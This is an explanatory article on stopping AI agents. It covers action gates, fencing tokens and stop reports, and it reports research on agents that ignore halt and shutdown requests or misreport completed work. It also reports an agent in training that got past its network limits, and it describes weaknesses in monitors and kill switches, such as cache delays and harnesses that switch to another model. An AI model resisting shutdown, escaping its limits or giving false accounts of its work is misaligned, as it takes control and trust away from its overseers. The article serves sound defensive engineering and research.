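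The work uncovered two bugs, both of which Khan fixed. Random testing found that a tool could request an action again while SoundGate was holding it, this time marking it as needing no approval. SoundGate released the action, then released it a second time if somebody approved the original request. The search through the model found that a late rejection could leave the gate with a record that it had both released and rejected the same action.

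### Repairs and costs

Khan connected SoundGate to all six frameworks and repeated the tests that each had failed. SoundGate blocked the unwanted effect in all five repetitions on each framework. On LangGraph, it cut the number of live-model runs with an effect during the pause from 215 to zero. CrewAI still kept its caller waiting past the time limit, because the gate can block an effect but can't interrupt a tool's calculations.

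A result of zero is unsurprising when the gate holds every risky action and the test then rejects it, so these runs mainly confirm that the connection between framework and gate works. That connection took 22 lines of code in Python and 42 in JavaScript, plus a change to each tool.

A gate that refused everything would pass the same tests, so Khan also checked whether SoundGate let legitimate work through. GPT-4o handled 20 customer-service tasks for a shop with the gate and the same 20 without it, and the test approved every change automatically. SoundGate released all 20 changes the agent requested. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, and at most 3.3, to tasks that lasted more than half a minute. Outcomes differed on eight tasks, and the agent did better with the gate on three of them. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible because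 the gate refused nothing. But 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

SoundGate can also handle far more requests than one agent would make. With its records in memory, it admitted up to about 375,000 actions per second. A safer mode saves each decision to disk before answering, so a crash can't erase a cancellation. In that mode, it admitted about 12,000 actions per second from 128 simultaneous clients, and a typical request took 7 to 11 milliseconds, depending on the number of clients.

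If the gate is down, a tool that gets no response from it must not act. Khan killed SoundGate partway through a run, and the next tool that called it did nothing. After a restart, the gate still recognised an action it had released before the crash. In another test with three copies of the gate, a new copy took over within 1.9 seconds after the lead copy failed.

Some gates let actions through when they fail. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks that compare an agent's tool calls with company policy. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead, so that faulty checks don't block legitimate work. That may suit a system meant to catch occasional mistakes, but it would make a poor Stop button, because the agent could act freely whenever the gate broke.

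### Every effect has to reach the gate

SoundGate can refuse only the actions that tools submit to it. If a developer forgets to connect the email tool, the agent can send emails after Stop and the gate will have no record of them. In computer security, the missing condition is called complete mediation. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes the 1975 definition: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

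Khan compares several ways to meet this condition on a Linux computer.

| Method | What it covers | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Code around each tool that asks the gate | Every tool that has this code | Any tool a developer forgot |
| A program that searches the code for forgotten tools | Direct calls to the tools on its list | Calls inside other people's libraries, or calls chosen while the program runs |
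| A private network with only the gate on it | All network traffic | Files, local messages between programs, shared memory |
| A check by the operating system on each connection | Network connections and messages to any address except the gate's | Files, local messages between programs, shared memory |
| An operating-system filter on what the tool may do locally | File writes, local messages, shared memory | Anything the filter's author left open |

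The methods differ most in what happens after a mistake. If the only protection is code around each tool, a tool that the developer forgot to wrap fails open, and its effects go through unnoticed. With the operating-system restrictions, the same tool fails closed. It can't connect to anything, so it produces an error the first time somebody uses it, and the developer finds out. Khan tested the local filter with a tool that tried to get around the gate by writing a file, messaging another program and using shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the filter and failed with it.

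A tool that can reach only the gate can't contact the hotel either, even after a release. A real system therefore needs another program, on the gate's side of the barrier, to send the request. Khan's framework tests didn't need one, because their tools only added lines to a local log.

In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that forwards requests. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and everything it does outside has to cross the machine's boundary. This matters especially for coding agents, because they can write and run scripts. A gate that only checks tool calls can detect that the agent started a script but not what the script does. At the boundary, tool calls and script actions both appear as file and network operations. The check adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request.

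Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no effect leaves the virtual machine unless the gate releases it, whatever the agent does. They assume that no other channels exist and that the gate and its host computer are trustworthy. They also treat the connection to the company that runs the model as internal and trust that company. They don't guarantee that the gate will release the right effects, since that can depend on what the user meant. A stop is easier in this respect because the gate can refuse everything without judging anyone's intentions.

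*AgentBouncer* (2026) also puts the gate at a low level, checking a program's requests to the operating system before they take effect. A language model judges the requests that no existing rule covers, and the system reuses the model's decisions for the rest of the run. A Stop button for such a system would have to override these stored approvals, or the agent could keep repeating any request the model had already allowed.

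An agent can often produce the same effect by several routes. *Metis* (2026) points out that different tools may pass through different checks on the way to equivalent effects, so a gate should report which routes it covers. In *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a gate into an operating system for agents, the gate checked 43 of the 59 routes from the agent to the system. Ten of the others only read information or did calculations, but six, including routes for fetching data and sending messages, reached protected resources. An earlier version had claimed 100 per cent coverage of 123 routes, but its author withdrew the claim. A gate's builder can evidently miss routes, so a figure of 100 per cent means little without a list of the routes counted.

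Withholding credentials from an agent reduces the danger if someone forgets to guard a connection. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design in which the model never receives the credentials for a payment service or a database. The model proposes an action, and the program that holds the credentials carries it out only with a signed token issued for that action. If the agent finds an unguarded connection to the payment service, it still can't log in. Unused tokens stay valid until they expire, so after a stop the program would also need to reject them.

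### Between the release and the commit point

Even if every effect passes through the gate, some may already be on their way when the traveller presses Stop. Khan says that SoundGate can't recall an approved payment once the payment service has the request. A gate couldn't recall the hotel booking at 9.6 seconds either.

A delay on the agent's side can also let an action through after a stop. Suppose the gate releases a booking at 9.9 seconds, but the computer running the tool freezes before the tool can send it. The traveller presses Stop, the gate cancels the run, and the screen shows "Stopped" at 10.1. At 10.5 the computer recovers and the tool sends the booking. SoundGate released nothing after the cancellation, so it followed its rules. But the booking passed its commit point after the traveller saw "Stopped", which breaks Khan's rule B4. Khan treats SoundGate's rule for cancelled runs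 as equivalent to B4, but SoundGate's rule is slightly weaker. The proofs don't reveal the difference because they cover the gate's answers, not when a tool acts on them.

If the tool checked with the gate again just before sending, the gap would be shorter but would still exist. Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking* that a program can pause at any point, including between its last check and the action. Some programs have paused for minutes while they cleared unused memory. The network can also delay data, as it did for about 90 seconds in one incident at GitHub. An expiring lease has the same weakness if only the sender checks it.

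The gap between the check and the action closes if the two are a single indivisible operation, as in Flask, a security design for operating systems (Smalley, 1999). When somebody withdraws a permission, the system can wait for operations in progress to finish or restart. Once the withdrawal is complete, the operation can't happen again under the old permission.

A gate that sends requests itself could do something similar. It would check for a cancellation and send the booking as one operation, and it would confirm a stop only after any send in progress had finished. No booking would then go out after the traveller saw "Stopped". If the tools send the requests, the gate could instead wait for each tool to report that it has used or given up its release, though a crashed tool would never report.

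Some actions also have more than one commit point. A payment service may reserve money first and collect it later. SoundGate treats these as separate actions, so a stop between them prevents the collection but leaves the money reserved.

### A number that the receiver checks

With these changes, the agent's side sends nothing after the stop, but the hotel may still receive and record a booking sent earlier. Only the hotel can refuse that booking, and to do so it needs a way to recognise that the request is out of date.

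*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a system Google used to let several programs agree on which of them is in charge of a task. Each time a program takes charge, Chubby increases a counter, and the program attaches the new number to everything it writes. A file server rejects any write whose number is lower than the current one, including a late write from a program that has since been replaced.

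Kleppmann calls this number a fencing token. In the trip example, suppose all the agent's requests to the hotel carry the number 34. When the traveller presses Stop, the gate raises the number to 35 and sends the hotel a notice carrying it. Meanwhile, the booking request is stuck in a queue.

| Time | What reaches the hotel's database | Its number | Highest number seen so far | The hotel's response |
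|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 s | A request for room prices | 34 | 34 | Sends the prices |
| 10.4 s | The notice of the stop | 35 | 35 | Replies that it has no booking |
| 12.0 s | The delayed booking request | 34 | 35 | Refuses the booking |

If the booking had reached the database at 10.2 seconds, the hotel would have accepted it, and its reply to the notice would have mentioned the room. In both cases, the traveller can be certain from the reply whether they have a booking. The token makes "no booking" final because the hotel will refuse any older request, however late it arrives, whereas without a token that answer would be final only if there were a limit on how late a request could arrive.

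The gate has to send the notice because the hotel can't know about number 35 until it receives something with that number. In Kleppmann's example, a second program takes over the task and its first write delivers the higher number, but after a stop, no program takes over. If the notice gets lost, the gate can safely send it again, but the outcome remains unknown until the hotel answers.

The hotel must compare the numbers when it records the booking. If it checked the request on arrival and then put it in a queue, the notice could arrive while the request was waiting, and the booking would still go through. The hotel also needs a separate count for each customer, or one traveller's stop would block everybody else's bookings. The program that cleans up after the stop has to use number 35 so the hotel will accept its request to cancel a room.

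The hotel could also check the current number with the gate each time instead of remembering the highest one. Burrows allows both methods. Checking would make the notice unnecessary, but before recording a booking the hotel would have to contact a customer's software, and wait if it was down.

### Why outside services rarely check

A fencing token works only if the receiver checks it. *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, Hazelcast's engineering post about a lock that issues these tokens, makes the general point that every component of the system has to take part.

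Google found this hard to arrange even though it controlled both sides. Burrows says that adding sequence numbers to every interaction in an existing system takes a lot of work, so Chubby adds them only where programs use locks. Some servers didn't support even that. For those, Chubby offers a cruder protection, which Burrows calls imperfect. If the program in charge crashes or disappears, nobody else can take over for a set time of up to a minute, in the hope that late messages arrive before then. For a traveller, the equivalent would be to wait a while before booking a different hotel.

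A hotel chain has less reason to cooperate than a team at the same company. It would have to store a number for every customer's agent and change its booking system to check that number, mostly to protect customers from their own agents. Payment services often accept a unique label with each request so that they can recognise a repeat, but these labels don't block a request that first arrives after a stop. The service hasn't seen the label before, so the payment goes through.

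The check is much easier to add when the same company runs the agent and the system it changes. For the file server, Burrows describes adding one number to each write request and one line that compares it with the current value. The online shop could add a similar check to its customer database. When somebody pressed Stop, the database would store the higher number and reject any batch of records that the agent had sent but the database had not yet committed.

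## What if the agent does not cooperate?

Most of the earlier methods for stopping a group of agents assume that each agent obeys the stop and reports truthfully. They allow for crash faults, in which a machine follows its instructions until some point and then does nothing more, but not for Byzantine faults, in which it may do anything. It might ignore a message, give different recipients different answers, or report that it has stopped and carry on. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A bug or a language model's mistake can cause a Byzantine fault without any bad intent.

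| Method | If a participant crashes | If a participant ignores or misreports the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | The others may have to wait | A company may keep a booking that the harness aborted |
| Snapshot | The recording never finishes | The record omits some requests but still looks consistent |
| Waiting for acknowledgements | "Stopped" never appears | "Stopped" appears while work goes on |
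| Counting messages | The harness never announces the end | The harness announces the end too early |
| Lease that only the agent checks | The agent does nothing more | The agent keeps acting after the lease expires |
| Gate that every effect must pass | The agent sends nothing new | The gate refuses anything new |

A crash can delay the harness in confirming that the agent is stopped as ordered, while a false report can make the harness confirm this wrongly. For example, if the car subagent omits its request to the rental company from its report, the harness finds nothing missing, and the traveller learns about the car only when the company sends a bill.

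More messages between the agents can only partly help. Suppose the harness tells the insurance agent to stop, but the car subagent claims the harness told it to continue. Either the harness gave two different orders or the car subagent is lying, and the insurance agent can't tell which. Lamport, Shostak and Pease prove that a group with *m* liars needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to reach agreement, so a group with one liar needs four. If every order carries a signature that nobody can forge, three are enough, because the car subagent can no longer invent an order from the harness.

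These procedures guarantee only that the honest participants agree with one another. That suits a database with several copies of its data, where the honest copies can outvote a faulty one. It doesn't restrain an agent that has the password to a mail server, because the agent can send an email without anyone else's agreement.

### Asking a running agent to stop

A harness can block tool calls with conventional code whether or not the model cooperates. The model's cooperation matters when the harness only passes the stop to the model as text, or when the person who wants the agent to stop doesn't control its harness. For example, if a stranger's agent has logged in to a server and started work, the server's owner can close the connection but can't switch the agent off.

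*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard line of text that a server can use to ask an agent to stay out or to stop. It resembles robots.txt, the file websites use to ask search engines to leave parts of a site alone. With the "halt" version, the server asks the agent to issue no more commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator, even if its task is unfinished.

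To test this, Munirathinam had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, carry out a routine check of a server's disk space, memory, workload and busiest programs, and then write a summary. The halt arrived after the first or second command. In 20 trials it appeared at the end of the command's output, in another 20 it came as a separate message in the conversation, and 20 more trials had no halt.

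Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials with a halt. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt, which was most of the remaining check. The model's final report mentioned the halt in all 20 trials where it came as a separate, more visible message, but in none where it was in the command output.

Models complied more often when asked not to start. Munirathinam also tested a notice, shown when the agent logged in, that barred automated access. GPT-4o-mini and Claude withdrew every time they received it, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 55 to 75 per cent of trials. In a smaller test, GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials, but went ahead in four of five when its instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check.

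The result of 0 out of 40 doesn't apply to every model. When Munirathinam repeated the halt experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of trials, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. The commands only read information, so continuing did no damage. The models might have responded differently if the next command had been a payment.

Munirathinam then added a program to the harness to end the loop when it finds the halt line. The program stopped the agent in all 120 trials, across six models, while asking the agent to stop worked in 23 per cent of trials on the same task. A perfect score is expected, since the program runs without any input from the model. But if it accepts the halt line from any source, anyone who can put the line on a web page that the agent reads can also stop the agent.

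### Is the request genuine?

A model has a good reason to distrust a stop that arrives as text, because an attacker may have written it. *ShutdownMod*, a test method, gives the model a way to check. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, added a shutdown request and recorded what a model did next. They used six scenarios:

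- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt requested by a human overseer
- a failure elsewhere in the company that needs the agent's computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- a notice that the team has cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95 per cent of its budget for text, with an order to stop

The model's instructions identified a trusted operator by a cryptographic key. When asked to shut down, the model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a separate program to check the signature on the request. The check was optional, and the model still had to decide what to do afterwards.

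The tests covered seven models and 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). With six scenarios and ten points of interruption, there were 63,000 tests in total. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

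Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without a trusted operator or signature check, and non-compliance was usually much higher. In another experiment, they hid the overseer's request in files and search results that the agent read during its task. The correct response was to continue, because the request didn't come from the operator. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

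| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, a model that obeys its operator may also obey an attacker. Gemini nearly always stopped for genuine requests, but also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped for only one hidden request, but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones.

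The signature check may not account for all of the improvement. The instructions that introduced it also named a trusted operator and gave the model an explicit way to stop, and either could have helped. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, but few of the models that gave them had used the check.

Agents sometimes did not comply even after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. These cases made up 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses in SWE-chat, 25.1 per cent in SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent in Terminal-Bench.

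The reasons models gave for not complying varied between collections. They put the task first in 12 per cent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 25.8 per cent on SWE-chat. In other responses, the stated reason was to finish work that was nearly complete. Kimi treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. Another model classified the responses by reason, and a stated reason may not have caused the behaviour.

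Some of the non-compliance on SWE-chat may come from models choosing the wrong label. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses there, the model agreed to stop and did not ask for a delay, but chose "postpone" instead of "stop". On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models simply issued the next command, so a harness that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. The increase matters because a well-designed task leaves its irreversible steps until last, so a late stop may prevent the most damage. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance instead peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end.

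A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Outside judges used by Biyani and colleagues found the tests based on SWE-chat significantly harder to recognise than those based on benchmarks, so the SWE-chat rates are probably a better guide to normal use. However, the judges' opinions don't show whether the models recognised the tests.

These rates are far lower than Munirathinam's, but Biyani and colleagues used newer models, told them whom to trust and gave them an explicit way to stop. They also scored only the first response to the request, ignoring any signature check, so a model that issued one more command and then stopped would count the same as one that never stopped.

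Even a low rate of ignored stops matters when many agents run together. Suppose a task uses 50 agents and each has an independent 1.4 per cent chance of ignoring a stop. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49 per cent. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so the real figure could differ a good deal.

### What the theory asks of an agent

Long before anyone could test whether AI agents resist shutdown, researchers worried that they might. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. An agent that pursues a goal usually has a reason not to cooperate, because it can achieve more if it keeps running. The paper looks for goals that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the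 press.

The agent must also make sure that the systems it creates obey the button. Otherwise, the traveller's agent could stop when told to while a subagent it had built without a stop function kept booking.

Soares and colleagues examine a proposal called utility indifference, which tries to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. For a plan *a*, let *N*(*a*) be the value that the agent expects if nobody presses it, and *S*(*a*) the value that it expects from shutting down if somebody does. The designer adds a correction of *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*) to the second case. If the probability of a press is *p*, the plan's total value is

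(1 − *p*)*N*(*a*) + *p*[*S*(*a*) + *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)] = *N*(*a*)

The agent gains nothing by preventing a press, because the total doesn't depend on *p*. But the total no longer includes *S*(*a*) either, so the agent ignores how well a plan works after a press. It will build a subagent without a stop function if doing so saves one cent. None of the paper's proposals met all the requirements.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies what an agent learns from interruptions. In one example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person switches it off and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the robot's reward, so it may learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

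"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. The paper shows that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property if the agent keeps exploring enough, because Q-learning evaluates an action by the best action that could follow. A related method called Sarsa needs a small change because it evaluates an action by the one that actually follows, which an interruption may have forced.

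In this theory, an interruption replaces the agent's next actions but doesn't affect what its earlier actions have set in motion. A safely interruptible travel agent wouldn't learn to avoid people who press Stop, but the hotel request it had already sent would still be on its way.

### Stops that need no consent

Perez lists six places where a halt can act, and only the first depends on the model obeying. The table shows what could keep running after a halt in each place.

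| Where the halt acts | What it ends | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through an instruction | The model's work, if it obeys | Everything, if it doesn't |
| The harness's connections to its tools | New tool calls over those connections | The model, and subagents with their own passwords |
| The server that runs the harness | The loop on that machine | Subagents on other machines, or a copy that somebody restarts |
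| The servers that run the model | New replies from those servers | Tool calls from the last reply, or a harness that switches to another model |
| The processors | Everything that runs on them | The harness, if it runs elsewhere, and copies of the model on other processors |
| The power supply | Every machine that depends on it | Subagents and copies of the model at other sites |

The lower in the system a halt acts, the less the agent can do about it, but the more unrelated work it interrupts. Even a halt at the model's servers can be hard to restrict to the intended users. Perez describes a U.S. export-control order of June 2026 that required Anthropic to cut off two models for anyone who wasn't a U.S. national. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. Anyone whose agent was halfway through a booking on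 one of these models, whatever their nationality, would have been left with an unfinished booking and no access to the model.

Stopping an uncooperative agent may require control of more data centres than any one company has, including the company that made the model. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, cites experts who point out that large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers build so that no single failure can shut them down.

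### When the automatic stop fails

Stan reports that OpenAI took hours to stop an agent it was training, even though it controlled the whole system. On 20 September 2026, the agent got past the limits on its network access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until about two and a half hours after the alert.

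OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but staff had to end it by hand. Nearly all of the delay came after a person acknowledged the alert. A faster alert could have saved at most about 12 minutes, while a working automatic stop could have saved more than two hours.

An organisation can find such a fault earlier by testing its stop on a harmless run. Two days before the incident, California's governor had ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works. After the incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

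### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering agents in training and testing as well as data processing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
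2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The agent can't continue by ignoring the order, because it needs the model's output for every further decision. However, a stop can take up to 35 seconds to have full effect. 凤凰网 attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers, in the permission check. Because of this cache, the software can briefly keep accepting a permission after Control Room has withdrawn it. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants stops to take effect immediately.

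If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns. An agent therefore can't escape a stop by disabling Control Room, but a fault in that one system can halt a lot of healthy research. By the time of the announcement, this protection covered all research on OpenAI's most capable models, and the company was extending it to other work. OpenAI's public services have a separate system for shutting down models.

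The 35 seconds start at the order to stop, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds can make seven more before the limit. The harness may also run tool calls left over from the last reply.

Ending a model's output does not recall requests the agent has already sent. If the traveller's agent had run under Control Room, the stop would not have recalled the delivered email or the hotel request already on its way. The subagent would also have sent the car request if the model had already written it, unless a gate blocked it.

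OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build agents on its models, describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can block a conversation. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the service detects a problem. OpenAI warns that a stopped request "does not undo earlier actions". An alert showing that OpenAI has registered a block also doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped.

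Whether OpenAI can stop the conversation also depends on how the developer connects to the model. With some connections, the service can recognise the next request as part of the same conversation and block it. With others, it can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. Requests through an older interface, Chat Completions, aren't covered at all.

Even after a successful block, the developer's harness has to cooperate. The guide tells it not to start further actions for that conversation or retry automatically. But many programs respond to a failed request by retrying or switching to another supplier. A harness that treated the block as an ordinary fault could send the whole conversation to another company's model, and the agent would carry on.

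## What should a stop report say, and how are unknown outcomes settled?

After a stop, somebody still has to find out what the agent did. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Abort That Left the Side Effect Billable* describes a user who presses Stop 200 milliseconds into an agent's reply. The screen clears, but the agent has already emailed a customer an invoice the user never approved. The connection's log shows that the user disconnected, the tool's log shows a success, and the mail company's records show a delivered message. Each record is accurate but covers only part of what happened, so a screen based on only one of them can mislead the user.

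A stop report lists every action the agent took or was about to take, with the outcome of each as far as anyone can establish it.

### Why the agent can't write the report

A stop report written by the agent may be incomplete or wrong, even though it is the easiest kind to get. The model only has the information that the harness put in its prompt, and that information may itself have gaps or errors.

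*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated online services where some requests timed out, took effect late or ran twice. Agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect. Often they could not have known about the duplicate. For example, when the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success message.

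The harness can also misinform the model. Joshi lists a fault in which a stop closes an open approval request and the harness tells the model "denied, do not retry", although nobody denied the request.

Ordinary code should build the stop report from the harness's log and the records of outside services. A model can reword the report to make it friendlier, but it shouldn't supply the facts.

### Five outcomes and three stages

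The report gives each action one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never started | The agent never sent the request and no longer can | No record of sending, and a confirmed stop from the part that would have sent it |
| Refused | The request had no effect and can't have one later | A rejection from a gate or the service, or proof that the request can't still take effect |
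| Done | The effect happened | Confirmation from the service |
| Done and compensated | The effect happened and a later action offset it | Confirmation of both, with any cost that remains |
| Unknown | Nobody can yet show which of the others applies | None, but the report should give the last answer received and the time of the next check |

The report should also say when the stop was ordered and by whom or what, since a monitoring program or another agent may have ordered it without the user noticing. Finally, it should list which systems have confirmed the stop, because a stop goes through three stages.

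| Stage | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Stop requested | The harness has logged the order |
| No new effects can begin | Every part of the agent has acknowledged the stop or can no longer act, for example because a gate blocks it |
| Every outcome known | The second stage is complete, and no action is still marked "unknown" |

A screen could show the three stages of a stop as "Stopping", then "Stopped, 2 outcomes unknown", then "Stopped, all outcomes known". An agent is stopped as ordered at the second stage and stopped as settled at the third. The "canceled" status in Agno is evidence only that an agent is stopped as ordered.

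### Write the intent first

Under Joshi's rule, the harness logs any call with side effects before the tool starts, and logs each result before showing it to anyone. If the harness crashes after the hotel confirms but before it logs the result, the log still has an entry without a result, so the harness can identify which call to check. If it logged the booking only after the hotel confirmed, the same crash would leave the traveller with a room and no record of it.

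An entry needs the exact request, the service it goes to, a key that identifies it and the prepared compensation. Marking the moment just before sending also helps. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, distinguishes three cases after a crash. If there is no entry, the agent sent nothing. If an entry exists with proof that sending never began, the system can safely drop the action. If sending may have begun, the outcome is unknown.

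An action counts as "never started" only if the log has no record of sending it and the stop is confirmed. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, identifies five points at which a crash can interrupt an action, from just after the system reserves it to just before it saves the result. Even at the earliest point, an entry marked "not sent" isn't conclusive, because another program may still be running and about to send the request.

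The stop order belongs in the log too. Joshi mentions a harness that left its crash marker in place after a deliberate stop, so a restart resumed the work the person had stopped. Joshi's harness passes each log entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so the entry survives if someone kills the harness but may not survive a power cut.

If the user resumes the conversation, the model needs accurate information about the interrupted calls. Joshi labels a call that may have run "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A call that never started should be labeled "not run". Joshi's harness makes this distinction for calls dropped during a live session, but after a crash it labels both kinds "unknown". This error is safe because it leads only to an unnecessary check. Some other harnesses accept no new messages until a person has dealt with the unknown outcome.

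Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much the log and the later checks each contribute. Xu interrupted an agent's actions with ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after an effect, and kept a separate record of what had happened. In one comparison, the full system recorded a final entry for all 170 effects, but recorded none without the action log and the functions built on it. In another test, Xu kept the log and the keys but switched off the post-crash checks. No effect happened twice, but the outcome stayed unknown after all 100 crashes, whereas the system settled all 100 with the checks on.

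A system can prevent duplicate actions without being able to tell the user what happened. Xu's results come from 24 constructed cases and a test database that answered queries correctly, so they would probably be worse with a real hotel's system. The full system completed about 42 actions per second on one machine, compared with 319 for the simplest version, but that difference hardly matters for an agent that books trips.

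The system also marked an action complete only if it could save the evidence. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. This is the right way for a stop report to fail, because a false "done" is harder to notice than an "unknown".

### One key for each intended action

An idempotency key is a unique label that the harness attaches to a request. If the hotel receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first and doesn't book another room. The harness should create the key when it logs the intent and save it before sending the request. Otherwise, a crash after sending could leave the harness without the key it needs to check what happened.

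*Nexus* (2026), another system for running agents, shows that a log can't replace keys. Its developers crashed an agent just after an outside service had saved a change. Six duplicates resulted when the log allowed the step to run again and the service ignored keys, but there were none when the service recognised them.

The harness should choose the key because models don't reliably reuse one. In Li's tests with services that accepted keys for every action, none of the 432 repeats that used the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key, 68 per cent caused duplicates, as did both repeats for which the agent had made up a new key. One of those new keys was the old key with "-retry1" added.

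*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that small changes in a prompt's wording can affect which key a model uses. The models received the correct key and a useless one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 trials when the useless one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other models always used the correct key.

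Calculating the key from the content of the request creates a different problem, because the key can match a change that the task requires. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after changing some data and the agent then wrote new code. They estimate that about a quarter of these recoveries did harm that remained at the end. Of the 30 harmful cases they confirmed, 20 duplicated an effect, and the others deleted data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. Content-based keys would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of these cases. But in 30 runs they would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied.

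Most of these runs used a simulated shop and a few models, many of them old, so the rate of one in four may not hold elsewhere. After a stop, the difficulty of telling a repeat from a separate action largely disappears, because the program that settles the outcomes works only through requests already in the log. Each key can therefore be the number of a log entry.

Keys also have limits on the receiving side. Stripe, a payment company, may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and it treats a repeat after the deletion as a new payment. It also rejects a repeat whose details differ from the original. Some payment services store a result only if the payment succeeded, so a repeat after an error runs the payment again. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers who receive a server error not to retry under a new key until they have resolved the original outcome.

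### Why "not found" does not mean "will not happen"

Suppose the harness looks up its hotel booking by key and gets "not found". Liu and colleagues list three possible explanations: the request has failed for good, it is still on its way, or it has succeeded but the lookup is out of date. The table shows how many bookings result from each possible response.

| What the harness does next | Request failed for good | Request still on its way | Booked, but lookup out of date |
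|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats it with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't repeat it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Research on retries usually aims for exactly one effect, which the first row achieves. But a traveller who has pressed Stop may want no room at all, and none of the rows guarantees that. Repeating the request with the same key settles the question by ensuring that the booking exists, and a traveller who doesn't want it then has to pay 40 euros to cancel.

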